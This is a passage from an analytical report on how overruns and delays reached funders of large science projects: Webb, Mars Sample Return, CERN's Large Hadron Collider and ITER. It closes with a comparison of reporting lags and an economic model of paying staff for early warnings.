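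The delay probably explains only part of the $2.3 billion increase in the estimate. At the panel's own rate of about $300 million per year of delay, three extra years would add $0.9 billion. Much of the rest presumably came from a fuller estimate of the work and larger reserves. Illingworth conceded that the panel's estimate had been "short and superficial."

Howard described the new plan as consistent with the 80% confidence level the panel had recommended. But in its budget request for 2013, NASA reported a 66% chance of meeting both the cost and the schedule, as GAO later noted.

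In July 2011 a House appropriations subcommittee proposed to stop the project by giving Webb no money for 2012. It cited the panel's report and argued that NASA would not control its costs until overruns had consequences. The Senate committee wanted to finish the telescope. In November Congress agreed to fund the new plan but capped development costs at $8 billion. It also directed GAO to assess the project every year and told NASA to give the auditors access to its data, staff and decision meetings.

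## NASA after 2010: Webb's later delays and Mars Sample Return

After 2010, Congress heard of trouble on Webb sooner, but the telescope still launched more than three years behind its new schedule. In 2023 NASA published an outside review of Mars Sample Return, another large mission, meant to bring rocks back from Mars, before committing to a cost. Congress ended its support for the mission a little over two years later.

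### The new plan of 2011

According to AIP, the House appropriators who tried to stop Webb in July 2011 used the 2010 panel's work to argue that NASA had underestimated the cost by as much as $1.4 billion. They rejected an amendment by Adam Schiff of California to restore the funds. The Senate committee offered more than the administration had requested. The final law covered Webb's higher costs with matching cuts to other NASA programs, which had not caused the overrun.

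The new baseline raised Webb's cost by 78% and moved the launch back 52 months, to October 2018. It included 13 months of schedule reserve, which is spare time for fixing problems without delaying the launch.

GAO's first annual report on Webb, sent to Congress in December 2012, found that managers were talking to one another much more. Goddard's director received weekly updates on risks, and senior NASA officials met Northrop Grumman's executives every quarter. A Goddard manager was spending at least half of each week at the company. NASA had also taken over responsibility for making the telescope's parts work together. Through detailed discussions with Northrop Grumman's engineers, the project had already learned that the spacecraft was likely to be too heavy.

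The arrangement was fragile, however. Government-wide cost-cutting took about $200,000 from the project's planned $1.2 million travel budget for 2012, when NASA was spending over $500 million a year on Webb. About 87% of the expected travel was for oversight that NASA had introduced because of the panel.

NASA's cost analysis had improved less. GAO judged the new estimate reasonably complete but only partly documented, accurate and credible. NASA's 66% confidence figure came from a summary timetable in which one task lasted more than four years, and the software left out some of the risks officials had entered. NASA had priced the 13 months of reserve at $121 million, while GAO calculated $204 million using Northrop Grumman's actual costs. However, an independent assessment for the project's standing review board came within 2% of NASA's total.

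GAO recommended that NASA repeat the risk calculation as the work progressed. Project officials replied that NASA's rules did not require this, and the agency did not repeat the calculation. In 2019, after the telescope had exceeded its cost limit, GAO asked again and NASA agreed.

### What Congress was told

GAO gave Congress a detailed report on Webb each year. SpaceRef's *James Webb State Telescope* (2014) reproduces the summary of the second report. The table shows how GAO's assessment changed.

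| GAO's report | What Congress learned |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | 14 months of schedule reserve, but probably only 7 for the last three of five test phases |
| January 2014 | Still 14 months; project generally on plan, but the main contractor's monthly performance had declined |
| December 2014 | Schedule risk had increased, with much work remaining |
| December 2016 | 6 months of reserve; on track for October 2018 and $8.8 billion |
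| February 2018 | All the original reserve used; launch moved to 2019 and likely to slip again; cost limit at risk |

The reassuring report of December 2016 came only nine months before the first delay. Its conclusion was reasonable given the trend. The project had used 8 months of reserve in the 35 months since January 2014, and at that rate it would need about 5 of its remaining 6 months in the 22 months before launch. But that rate mostly reflected building the parts, and GAO had warned in 2012 that problems usually appear when engineers assemble and test them. By September 2017 the reserve was gone, and NASA moved the launch to between March and June 2019.

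Shortly afterward, the project determined that it needed several more months because the first attempt to fold and unfold the sunshield had shown that the work would take longer than planned. In February 2018, GAO told Congress that the new schedule had only a month and a half of reserve left and that another delay was likely. In March, NASA announced that the launch would be delayed to May 2020.

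The reporting lag for this problem was therefore at most about five months, compared with about 27 months for the 2008 shortfall. The two cases are not fully comparable, since a slow sunshield test is easier to recognize than a budget that was wrong from the start. Still, Congress had known since 2012 where the schedule was weak, and its auditors predicted the second delay before NASA announced it.

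### The Young board

NASA then appointed a ten-member independent review board under Tom Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive and NASA center director. The board worked for two months and agreed not to name some of the staff it interviewed. NASA (2018) published the board's report with the agency's replies.

Three small mistakes had caused much of the damage:

- Workers cleaned valves in the propulsion system with a solvent that harmed them, because nobody had asked the manufacturer whether it was safe. The valves had to come out of the spacecraft for repair or replacement.
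- A technician wired a test incorrectly and sent too much voltage through some sensors. The inspector had taken the technician's word that the wiring was right.
- To stop fasteners from snagging the sunshield, workers tightened the locking nuts only until they were level with the ends of the bolts. The nuts no longer locked, and after a test with loud sound the engineers found loose parts in the spacecraft.

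The board estimated that the loose fasteners delayed the project by about seven months. Its schedule analysis gave the project a 70% chance of being ready by August 1, 2020 without them, and by March 7, 2021 with them. Young also blamed the telescope's complexity, "excessive optimism" and inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, according to Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost*.

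NASA could not have reported the loose nuts before the test shook them free, but better reporting might have helped with the slow pace of work, which was visible in the project's own data. From July 2017 to March 2018, the project finished only about half of its scheduled tasks. About 70% of the remaining work was already planned for six- or seven-day weeks, which left little room to catch up.

The board found that reports of problems became milder as they moved up to senior management. Goddard's monthly reports largely matched the monthly reports to NASA's science directorate. But the summaries for quarterly reviews and more senior meetings could be read as playing down how serious the problems were. Some used yellow for a "minor issue," although in NASA's practice yellow marks a known problem that may compromise the project's success. Before 2010, headquarters had misread red ratings that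 were broadly correct. In 2018, some of the ratings were too mild, although the board did not accuse anyone of softening them on purpose.

A 2011 reform had made Goddard's director responsible for carrying out the project, but by 2018 that responsibility had also become unclear. Some people told the board that the director was responsible for the mission's success, while others thought the director only had to supply staff and buildings. They also disagreed about whom Webb's program director reported to.

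NASA accepted the intent of all the recommendations and promised to use the same rating charts at every level. In a later report, GAO credited NASA with keeping up its improved oversight after 2018.

The new launch date was March 30, 2021. The board calculated that the delay would cost about $1 billion by multiplying the project's recent monthly spending, $34.7 million, by the 29 months added. NASA raised the total by less, from $8.835 billion to $9.66 billion, presumably because money already in the budget could cover some of the delay. Development alone would cost $8.8 billion, which exceeded the $8 billion limit Congress had set in 2011.

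### How accurate were the outside estimates?

Webb launched in December 2021. The table compares the successive plans.

| Plan or estimate | Total cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's baseline before the 2010 review | $4.96 billion | June 2014 |
| Independent panel, October 2010 | $6.5 billion | September 2015 at the earliest |
| NASA's new baseline, September 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 |
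| NASA's commitment after the Young board, June 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 |

Webb's cost grew by $4.70 billion from the original baseline to the 2018 commitment. The 2010 panel predicted $1.54 billion of that growth, or about a third, and 15 months of the 90-month delay, or a sixth. NASA's own plan a year later allowed for about four-fifths of the cost growth and more than half of the delay.

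The panel's $6.5 billion estimate depended on extra early money, most of which Webb did not get, so the estimate was never tested under the conditions it assumed. The panel was right that the old budget could not work, but a funder who had treated $6.5 billion as the likely price would still have been short by about a third of the final bill.

The Young board had an easier task, since most of the telescope existed. Young told reporters that NASA had a "very high probability" of keeping the new date if it carried out the recommendations rigorously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems* (2018). The telescope launched almost nine months after that date. Both outside reviews were more realistic than the plans they replaced, but still too optimistic about the schedule. A funder would have done better to treat their dates as the earliest plausible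 ones.

### Mars Sample Return before a commitment

The rover Perseverance has been collecting samples of Martian rock since 2021. NASA planned to land another spacecraft nearby, carrying a small rocket that would launch the samples into orbit around Mars. An orbiter from the European Space Agency would catch the samples and bring them to Earth.

NASA originally limited the American share of Mars Sample Return's cost to less than $3 billion. In 2020, before the program entered its first formal phase, an independent board called its plans "virtually non-executable." NASA redesigned the mission and later dropped a separate rover that was to fetch the samples. In May 2023, it set up a second board of 16 members, led by Orlando Figueroa, a former head of its Mars program. The board's report, *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report* (2023), is dated September 1, and NASA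 released it on September 21.

The board found a "near zero probability" that the spacecraft would be ready for their planned launches in 2027 and 2028. The earliest realistic launch date was 2030, which would require more than $1 billion a year for at least three years. The table compares the board's cost ranges with earlier figures, including one that Physics Today reports from a survey of planetary scientists' priorities.

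| Source of the figure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Survey of research priorities, 2022 | $5.3 billion |
| Program's estimate, July 2022 | $5.9 billion |
| NASA's budget estimate, early 2023 | $5.6 billion |
| Program's figure for the 2025 budget, May 2023 | $7.2 billion |
| Board, current design launching in 2030 | $8.0 billion to $9.6 billion |
| Board, alternative designs launching from 2030 to 2035 | $8.4 billion to $10.9 billion |

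The low end of each of the board's cost ranges has about a 50% chance of being enough, and the high end about an 80% chance. Unlike the 2010 panel, this board had cost specialists produce a full independent estimate, and it checked the result against cost growth on earlier Mars missions.

The program's own figure had therefore risen by $1.3 billion in ten months, before the board reported, and staff could see that the official budget was too small. The board added a much higher cost range and said publicly that the launch dates were impossible. It also advised NASA not to set a baseline until the design, schedule and likely funding were consistent. Engineers had still not settled the design of the container that would hold the samples, and each change to it forced changes to the rocket, the lander and the orbiter.

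Some of Webb's weaknesses recurred. The headquarters office had one senior official and one contractor to watch the program's costs and schedule, so NASA again had too few analysts to check what the project reported. Nobody had independently calculated the chance that any of the three main American parts would meet both its cost and its schedule. The board wrote that NASA had not applied the most important lessons of its own study of large missions, including the need to admit how uncertain early estimates are.

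NASA (2024) was more favorable, citing the two boards as evidence that it was using that study. The reviews did come earlier in the project than Webb's, but three years after the first board condemned the plan in 2020, the program still had a budget that the second considered unrealistic.

### Did early discovery save money?

In response to the review, NASA postponed the program's move into its next phase, SpaceNews reported. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that in January 2025 Bill Nelson, the departing Administrator, left the choice of a new design to the incoming Trump administration, whose budget request for 2026 proposed to cancel the mission. Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but nothing specifically for this one (Smith, 2026). *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*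 (Brown, 2026) dates the end of congressional support to January 2026.

The review probably saved money, in that Congress never committed to a mission that would have overrun badly. If NASA had set a baseline of $5.6 billion and the board's range was right, the overrun would have been between $2.4 billion and $5.4 billion. At the upper end, the cost would have nearly doubled, as Webb's did. By the time Congress learned the scale of Webb's overrun, NASA had spent about $3 billion and had much of the hardware, so cancelling would have wasted a large investment.

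But Congress also has no samples, and whether that is a good result depends on what they are worth. If Congress would have paid $6 billion for them but not $11 billion, the review let it make the right decision before most of the money was spent. If they are worth $11 billion, Congress has given up something valuable and may only have postponed the spending, since a later mission could cost as much.

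The review board considered the mission a national priority and recommended lower annual budgets and simpler designs rather than cancellation. More than a year later, a new administration with its own priorities proposed canceling it. Still, the $11 billion figure became the main argument against the mission, and Mars Sample Return, unlike Webb, had no nearly finished hardware to help protect it. Webb's managers had revealed the full cost late and kept their project, a precedent that could discourage others from disclosing problems early.

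In January 2027 a new NASA team will begin a year-long study of cheaper ways to retrieve the samples, and will consider whether the agency can relax some of the mission's requirements. Perseverance is still collecting samples. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission in 2028 and bring rocks back in 2031.

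## Projects paid for by many governments: CERN in 2001 and ITER since 2013

Congress could end its support for Mars Sample Return on its own, but no single government could have ended support for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, or for ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. A council of member states pays for each project, and its delegates learn most of what they know about it from a shared staff. Proposals for a joint AI laboratory often use CERN as a model.

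CERN's council learned in September 2001 that the LHC would cost about a third more than it had approved, and agreed on a remedy within nine months. At ITER, some member governments have known for years at a time that the official schedule was wrong, while the council left it in place.

### A fixed budget without a reserve

CERN had 20 member states in 2001. Their delegates, mostly from science ministries, sit on a council that usually decides by consensus, and a finance committee examines the accounts. The members pay into a single budget of about 1 billion Swiss francs a year. That budget has been roughly constant since 1981, and the council leaves managers great freedom over how to spend it, according to *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015).

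In 1996 the council gave the collider 2.6 billion francs for materials and no contingency. It also cut CERN's general budget by 9.3%, according to Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002). Roger Cashmore, the laboratory's director for collider programs, later told Physics World (*Collider costs shake CERN*) that an American project would have added 40% to the base price. That would have been about 1 billion francs, enough to cover the whole 2001 overrun. So the council had approved a budget that experienced people expected to fail, though CERN's managers had accepted it.

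### How the news reached the council

The first sign of trouble came in 1999, when companies bid to make a first batch of the collider's superconducting magnets at about twice the planned price. Luciano Maiani, CERN's director-general at the time, recalled in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that the project leader, Lyn Evans, advised against accepting. Evans thought the companies were charging for risks they did not yet understand, so CERN paid for more prototypes to reassure them. The bids for the full set in 2001 were considerably lower, but still about 30% too high.

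CERN began a bottom-up review of the collider's cost in March 2001 and finished it at the end of August, according to CERN's *Message from the Director General Final costs to completion of LHC* (2001). Maiani later recalled ordering the estimate in September, but the message to staff was written at the time and is probably more reliable. On September 19 he told the Finance Committee that the extra cost was about 850 million francs.

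The lag was about three weeks if counted from the completed review, or 21 to 33 months if counted from the bids of 1999. The shorter figure is fairer for the total cost, because CERN had no up-to-date total to report before 2001. Robert Aymar, who led the outside review that followed, noted in a retirement talk for Evans that CERN had made no new cost analysis from 1996 to 2001, despite many changes to the project. He also called the project office too small (Aymar 2010, *The end of an ERA*). The council could have asked for a new estimate in any of those years.

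The council did learn late about part of the overrun, which some people inside CERN had known about much earlier. With the previous director-general's approval, Evans had spent 120 million francs on prototypes and charged them to the collider, although the plan was to pay for prototypes from the laboratory's general budget. Maiani had approved another 20 million in 1999 but says he learned of the 120 million only during the review.

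Maiani also said CERN had set its original figures through a practice he called "planning for success." If a group said it needed 100, managers wrote down 80 and left the group to find the difference. He tried the same thing in 2001, but the groups would not sign for 80. They had higher estimates in 1996 too, but managers overruled them one at a time, so the total that reached the council did not show the disagreement.

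### The size of the overrun

CERN gave its outside reviewers a breakdown in January 2002, by which time the figure had risen slightly. *Making the LHC* (Maiani, 2014) reproduces the breakdown.

| Extra cost | Million francs |
|---|---|
| Building the machine and its underground areas | 475 |
| Prototypes | 143 |
| Computing | 120 |
| CERN's share of the detectors | 56 |
| Infrastructure and support | 53 |
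| Older accelerators that feed the collider | 26 |
| Radioactive waste | 14 |
| Total | 887 |

Only the first item was an overrun on things in the original budget. It came to about 18% of the 2.6 billion francs, the percentage Maiani used in public, while the total announced in September was 33%. CERN had never properly costed most of the other items, because it had always treated them as general laboratory expenses. The Super Collider's baseline had a similar gap.

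At the September meeting Maiani also listed research that CERN might want to fund later, which took the total above 1 billion francs. The Dutch delegate asked him to resign. Maiani later considered it a clear mistake to have put everything in one package. Mixing optional research with the cost of finishing the collider probably was a mistake, but the delegates did need the rest of the list. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) quotes Ian Halliday, the British delegate, asking how CERN had got into this "without warning us earlier." Hermann Schunck, the council's German vice president, thought managers had not taken the tight budget seriously, because they had kept starting new programs.

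### The Aymar committee

In December 2001 the council froze 53 million francs, 5% of CERN's budget for the following year, and set up an external review committee under Aymar. Member states nominated candidates, and Aymar chose eight, a mixture of physicists and financial managers (CERN, 2001). The committee reported to the council.

Aymar already knew the project. He had chaired an earlier review of the collider in 1993 and refereed the design of its magnets, and in 2004 he succeeded Maiani as director-general. But the committee had five months and very good access, more of both than the reviewers of NIF had in March 1999. Its members met staff at every level, including people who approached them unofficially, according to CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside*.

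The committee found the collider technically sound. It blamed the crisis on "serious weaknesses" in cost awareness and control, contract management and financial reporting, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002). Aymar said that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and had not really thought about cost. He also thought CERN had not given the collider the priority it needed after 1996. He later recalled that many committees had circulated a lot of information that was "not clearly linked to decisions."

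The committee made about 20 recommendations, including that CERN adopt earned value, which Aymar said had been normal elsewhere for 10 to 20 years. CERN also began to include staff salaries in its cost calculations. Leaving them out had made in-house work look cheaper than it was, Aymar told Physics Today (*Recipe for LHC Success*, 2002). The council accepted the recommendations in June 2002 and began planning an independent audit committee, according to CERN (2002).

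Maiani apologized to the Finance Committee in November 2001 and accepted full responsibility. In *Changing the culture of big science* (Maiani, 2002), he explained that the 18% overrun was proportionally similar to the one on CERN's previous collider, but on a bill three times as large. A laboratory could quietly absorb the smaller sum but not the larger one. He concluded that big projects should measure contingency in absolute terms. This reasonably explains why the overrun became a crisis, but not why nobody had added up the costs for five years.

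### How CERN paid, and why the collider survived

The member states did not raise their contributions. Maiani later said that CERN found roughly 300 million francs by cutting other work and roughly 400 million by taking longer to pay. It shut two older accelerators for the whole of 2005, moved staff to the collider and stopped nearly all research on future machines. About 1,200 staff demonstrated against the plan in March 2002. Switzerland paid 90 million francs of its future contributions early, and the European Investment Bank lent 300 million euros to cover the years when payments would be highest.

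The collider's start also moved to 2007. In late 2001 Maiani said a delay to ease the finances "would not be acceptable." A few months later CERN concluded that the superconducting cable would arrive too late for the old date anyway, and the delay then helped pay for the overrun.

The new estimate was much more accurate than the old one. In December 2002 CERN put the accelerator's cost at 4.8 billion francs, this time including staff. The comparable figure in 2009 was just under 5 billion, about 4% more. The schedule was less reliable, and the collider first circulated beams in September 2008, more than a year late, mainly because the pipes for its liquid helium did not meet specifications when they arrived. Nine days later a faulty connection destroyed about 50 magnets, a failure CERN could hardly have reported in advance.

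Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb give several reasons why this collider survived and the American one did not. CERN faced no annual fight over appropriations, and no parliamentary committee could summon its director. Countries outside CERN had made firm commitments before construction began. CERN also had an experienced team that stayed together under one project leader.

The combination of a steady budget and an existing laboratory probably mattered most. The overrun was about 80% of one year's income, and an organization that expects the same income every year can cover that by spreading out payments, closing other programs and borrowing from a bank against future income. The Texas laboratory had no other program to cut and no assured income. Money already spent is a weaker explanation, since CERN had spent only about 30% of the eventual estimate by the end of 2001.

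The council's powers were useful once it learned of the problem. It froze money, appointed reviewers and refused a bailout, which forced CERN to choose between the collider and its other science. But the arrangement had made late discovery more likely, because delegates who leave managers alone, in an organization that no parliament questions directly, are unlikely to notice that nobody has updated the cost estimate.

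### ITER's council, center and agencies

Like CERN, ITER has a treaty and a council, but it had no existing laboratory to build on. It is meant to show that fusion can produce ten times the power needed to start the reaction. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European Union pays almost half of the construction cost, and the other members pay about 9% each.

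Most of these contributions are parts rather than cash. Each member's national or regional agency orders its share of the components from the member's own industry, so that every member gains experience of building a fusion reactor. Six members make superconducting cable for the magnets, and factories in Korea and Europe make different sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. The central ITER Organization in France designs the machine, sets technical standards and assembles the parts. The council appoints the director-general and approves the schedule and the central budget.

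The director-general does not control the agencies, which answer to their own governments. Science (2014) reported that when the agencies disagreed with the center, they sometimes put pressure on it through their delegates to the council. Nobody had a total cost, because each member prices its own parts in its own currency. Nobody had a full picture of the timing either. Each agency knew when its factories could deliver but needed final designs and site dates from the center, which based its schedule on the agencies delivering as planned.

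According to GAO's 2014 audit *Fusion Energy*, American officials believed when they signed the ITER agreement in 2006 that the design was 80% to 90% complete. It turned out to be about 40% complete. The estimated cost of the American contribution rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013, and about $540 million of the later growth came from delays, some of them caused by limits on American funding. The Department of Energy had planned to set a baseline in 2007, but by 2014 it still had none and was aiming for late 2015, largely because it could not fix its own dates while the international schedule was unreliable. Without a baseline, Congress had no approved figure to measure the project against.

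### The assessment of 2013

The treaty requires the council to appoint an outside assessor every two years to judge whether the management is sound. According to *Article 18 Management Assessment*, a page from the Russian legal database Garant, the council decides the scope of the assessment, and the assessor takes instructions from nobody and reports only to the council.

The council chose William Madia's firm for the third assessment. Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked with Charles Shank, a retired Berkeley professor, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary. All three were Americans, and the United States had threatened to leave more often than any other member, but nobody seems to have disputed the findings on those grounds.

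According to GAO, the assessors found that staff had developed schedules they thought more realistic than the official one from 2010, but senior managers insisted on keeping the official schedule and staff could not openly challenge it. The assessors called the leadership weak and the organization top-heavy. They also criticized the council, which acted only when all the members agreed and often voted for political reasons, with serious effects on cost and schedule. Their 11 recommendations included a realistic schedule, fewer senior managers and a new director-general sooner than planned.

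The council received the assessment in November 2013 and publicly conceded that the project faced delays that needed immediate attention (ITER Organization, *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions*, 2013). After a special meeting in February 2014, the council announced that it had unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER Organization, *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management*, 2014). The announcement did not describe what the assessors had found.

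The council also restricted the assessment to a few senior managers and council members. Robert Iotti, its chairman, told *Science* that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might read the assessment as describing "a major failure," which was not what the assessor had intended. The *New Yorker* then obtained the executive summary, which warned that the project "could drift out of control," and published it on its website. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) shows that by March 5 an American fusion group was offering copies of the assessment to anyone who asked.

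The council's caution had some merit, since an assessor who expects publication may soften the criticism. But parliaments also needed the findings, because they vote the money. In the United States, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded ITER, was already threatening to withhold $150 million. No member left after the leak, so the damage the council feared was either small or manageable.

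Publication might also have made it harder to ignore the assessors. A 2011 review by an Indian team had raised many of the same problems, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). When the magazine's reporter asked what was different this time, Iotti said the council's attitude had changed and it would now act. By that account, the council had known of the problems for two years and done too little about them.

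Osamu Motojima, the director-general, agreed with all the recommendations and said he was already making "dramatic changes" to the organization. He added that political pressure had sometimes kept him from appointing the best-qualified people, because senior posts had to reflect each member's share of the funding. Iotti thought Motojima could have resisted more, but accepted that some obstacles were outside his control. Bernard Bigot replaced Motojima in March 2015.

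### Official dates and real ones

Staff could not challenge the schedule openly, but their governments had independently worked out that it was wrong. In 2013 the Department of Energy told its ITER office to plan for first plasma, the machine's first test with hot gas, in 2023 instead of 2020. Europe's agency estimated in April 2014 that construction was at least 30 months late, according to a European Parliament record of an audit. A 30-month delay from the end of 2020 would mean mid-2023, in line with the American estimate. Iotti said in February 2014 that ITER had no believable schedule, yet 2020 remained the official date.

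One reason is probably that all seven members must agree to a new date, and each must then find more money. A delegate who doubts the official date can plan for a later one at home without starting an argument about the schedule and funding. Countries with strong agencies will manage this better than those that rely on the central organization.

In 2015 Bigot's team proposed first plasma in 2025 and €4.6 billion of extra spending. The council asked an outside panel under Albrecht Wagner, a former head of Germany's DESY laboratory, to check the proposal. The panel considered the date reasonable but not the extra cost, according to Physics Today's *Report supports ITER's delayed schedule but not its ballooning budget* (2016). It also noted that the schedule had no contingency. The Department of Energy agreed, called 2025 "not realistically achievable" and suggested 2028, Physics World reported.

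The later date would have cost the United States $4.76 billion instead of $4.65 billion, only about 2% more. The council nevertheless adopted 2025 for first plasma and 2035 for operation with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that ITER needs for its main experiments. A panel can honestly call a schedule reasonable if it means that the work could be done in that time, but a funder wants to know whether it is likely to be. The plan had no reserve, so ITER was unlikely to meet its schedule.

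| Year | Official date for first plasma | What others were saying |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2014 | 2020 | 2023 (Department of Energy); at least 30 months late (Europe's agency) |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2028 (Department of Energy) |
| 2020 | 2025 | Not achievable (ITER's own leaders) |
| 2023 | 2025 | No reliable estimate yet (ITER's spokesperson) |

### Defects, the regulator and the 2024 baseline

ITER's leaders first warned in 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*. The pandemic had closed factories and slowed deliveries. Engineers then found faults in large parts that had already arrived. The edges of some of the vacuum vessel's nine sections did not line up well enough for welding. The thermal shield panels, which keep heat away from the magnets, also had defective welds on their cooling pipes.

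In January 2022, before ITER had decided what to do about the vessel, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, withheld permission to start welding the sections together, a step that would be very hard to undo. ASN wanted better evidence about the misaligned edges, the protection of workers from radiation, and whether the foundations could carry the weight of the shielding. Because ITER has to follow French nuclear safety law, ASN could stop the work without the consent of ITER's council, which had spent years accepting schedules that its own members doubted.

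By August 2023, staff were discussing various estimates of the delay. Laban Coblentz, ITER's spokesperson, told *Physics Today* that none were official or reliable, and that there could be no official estimate until managers had prepared a new baseline. The council saw the proposed baseline in June 2024, and ITER announced it in July, under a new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi.

| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
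|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full power | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

The new plan added about €5 billion to the cost. The first line of the table overstates the delay, because the 2025 start would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 start is meant to begin real research with many more of the parts in place. The main experiments have slipped by four years.

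ITER attributed the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and the repairs. Nobody could have reported the pandemic or a bad weld in 2016, but both sets of reviewers had warned that the plan had no contingency, so some delay was predictable then.

The four years between the first warning and the new dates are harder to judge. ITER's leaders did not hide that 2025 was impossible, but they left the members to guess how much later the machine would be. Until engineers had examined the faulty parts and agreed on repairs, any single date would have been a guess. But the leaders could have given a range, which governments could have used to plan their own budgets and research, as the Department of Energy could have used the engineer's early range at NIF.

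In April 2025, workers lowered the first of the repaired vessel sections into the assembly pit. As of late 2026, the 2024 schedule puts ITER about eight years from its first research operation and about thirteen from its first experiments with deuterium and tritium.

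## Why the bad news came late: the cases compared

ITER's member governments knew that the 2020 start date was wrong and left it in place, while managers at Livermore kept their bad news from almost everyone above them. The table compares these and the other main cases, with each reporting lag measured from the first written sign of trouble.

| News | First written sign | Agency or laboratory leaders knew | Funder knew | Reporting lag | What happened to the news |
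|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider: cost near $12 billion | Fall 1990, independent cost estimate | Fall 1990 | By May 1991 | About 8 months at most | Overruled by the department |
| Super Collider: missing foreign money | Fall 1990, internal document | Fall 1990 | May 1991 from the document; January 1993 officially | About 8 months, or over 2 years officially | Hidden |
| Super Collider: construction overrun | By August 1992, subcontractor's cost reports | After GAO asked for an analysis | February 1993 | At least 6 months | Misread; some reports altered |
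| NIF: first overrun | December 1998, engineer's warning | June 1999 | September 1999 | About 9 months | Hidden |
| Webb: 2008 budget | July 2008, threats and independent estimate | Had the figures in 2008, understood them in October 2010 | October 2010 | About 27 months | Misread; independent estimate overruled |
| Webb: sunshield delay | Fall 2017, folding test | Fall 2017 | February 2018 | About 5 months at most | Reported |
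| Mars Sample Return: cost | May 2023, program's new figure | May 2023 | September 2023 | About 4 months | Reported by an outside board |
| Large Hadron Collider: cost | August 2001, new estimate | August 2001 | September 2001 | About 3 weeks, or 21 to 33 months from the 1999 bids | Reported, but managers had overruled higher estimates in 1996 |
| ITER: 2020 start date | By 2013, American planning date and outside assessment | 2013 | November 2013 | Months at most | Overruled by managers, then by the council until 2016 |

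Deliberate concealment explains less of the delay in these cases than one might expect. The longest delay concerned Webb's 2008 budget, and NASA headquarters was receiving "red" ratings for most of that time. At NIF, where managers did hide the news, the delay was a third as long. For the Super Collider's total cost and ITER's start date, the funder had the figures fairly soon, but people with the power to act on them chose not to.

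The lags are not strictly comparable. CERN's three-week lag looks excellent partly because nobody had recalculated the collider's cost for five years. A project that avoids writing down a forecast can still have a short lag when it finally does, so a funder also needs to know how often the project updates its estimates.

### The price of an early warning

Economists have studied what a funder would have to offer staff to make them report trouble. The standard treatment is a mathematical model in *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997). In the model, the funder first sets the terms of pay. The staff then decide how hard to work, which the funder cannot see, and privately learn the project's chance of success. They report that chance, truthfully or not, and the funder cancels the project or lets it run. If it runs, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and the funder pays the staff accordingly.

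A funder with full information would cancel any project whose chance of success is below a break-even point:

break-even chance = loss from failure ÷ (loss from failure + gain from success)

If success is worth $2 billion to the funder and failure costs it $1 billion, the break-even chance of success is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%.

The first result is that the funder pays nothing extra for honesty if it acts on the warning without disturbing the project, for example by licensing a rival technology as a backup. The project still runs to the end, and its outcome is still evidence of how hard the staff worked, so the funder can go on paying for results.

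Cancelling a project removes evidence of how hard its staff worked, because nobody learns how it would have ended. Staff who did little work can report poor prospects and avoid being judged on the result. To keep people working hard, the funder must therefore offer a larger bonus for success. It must also pay staff whose warnings lead to cancellation, or they will stay silent. In the best contract, staff earn most if the project succeeds, least if it fails after they encouraged the funder to continue, and an amount in between if their warning leads to cancellation.

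The middle payment depends on what staff would give up by reporting trouble that ends the project. Suppose they receive a bonus of 12 if the project succeeds and nothing extra if it fails. If the chance of success is 25%, they expect 0.25 × 12 = 3 if the project continues, so they will report the trouble only if doing so pays them at least 3.

The funder could reduce that payment by promising to act on only some warnings. If a warning ends the project only half the time, the staff keep their expected 3 in the other half.

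- If the funder pays for every warning, the staff get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from the chance of continuing, so a reward of 1.5 brings them up to 3.
- If the funder pays only when it cancels, they get 1.5 plus half the reward, so the reward must still be 3.

The average reward is 1.5 per warning in both cases, half what it was when every warning ended the project. But the funder also expects to pay 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in success bonuses on the projects it continues, so the staff still receive 3 in total on average.

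The promise also obliges the funder to continue some projects it expects to lose money on. At a 25% chance of success, the project above has an expected return of 0.25 × $2 billion − 0.75 × $1 billion = −$250 million. Continuing half of such projects costs the funder an average of $125 million per warning. The promise doesn't reduce the staff's total pay, so the funder would do much better to pay the full 3 and cancel.

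Levitt and Snyder recommend a more limited promise for a different reason. Their funder sets its cutoff somewhat below the break-even point and continues projects that fall between the two. A project with a 32% chance of success has an expected loss of only $40 million, and the loss shrinks to zero as the chance approaches 33%. In return, more projects run to a real outcome, which gives staff more reason to work hard. The promise is difficult to keep, because once a warning arrives, the funder would rather cancel every project below 33%. If staff expect those cancellations, honest reports become so expensive that the funder may do better not to ask for them.

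Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data and supported their model with anecdotes, but it fits NIF fairly well. Reports of problems could reduce the university's $5.6 million performance fee, while the project's cost eventually rose by about $1 billion. A bonus for early warning would have been cheap by comparison, but it might not have been enough, because managers at the laboratory believed that its future depended on the laser.

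Congress has sometimes done the opposite of what the model implies it should do. It kept funding Webb even though the size of its shortfall came out only when a panel reviewed the project in 2010, but ended support for Mars Sample Return after an early warning.

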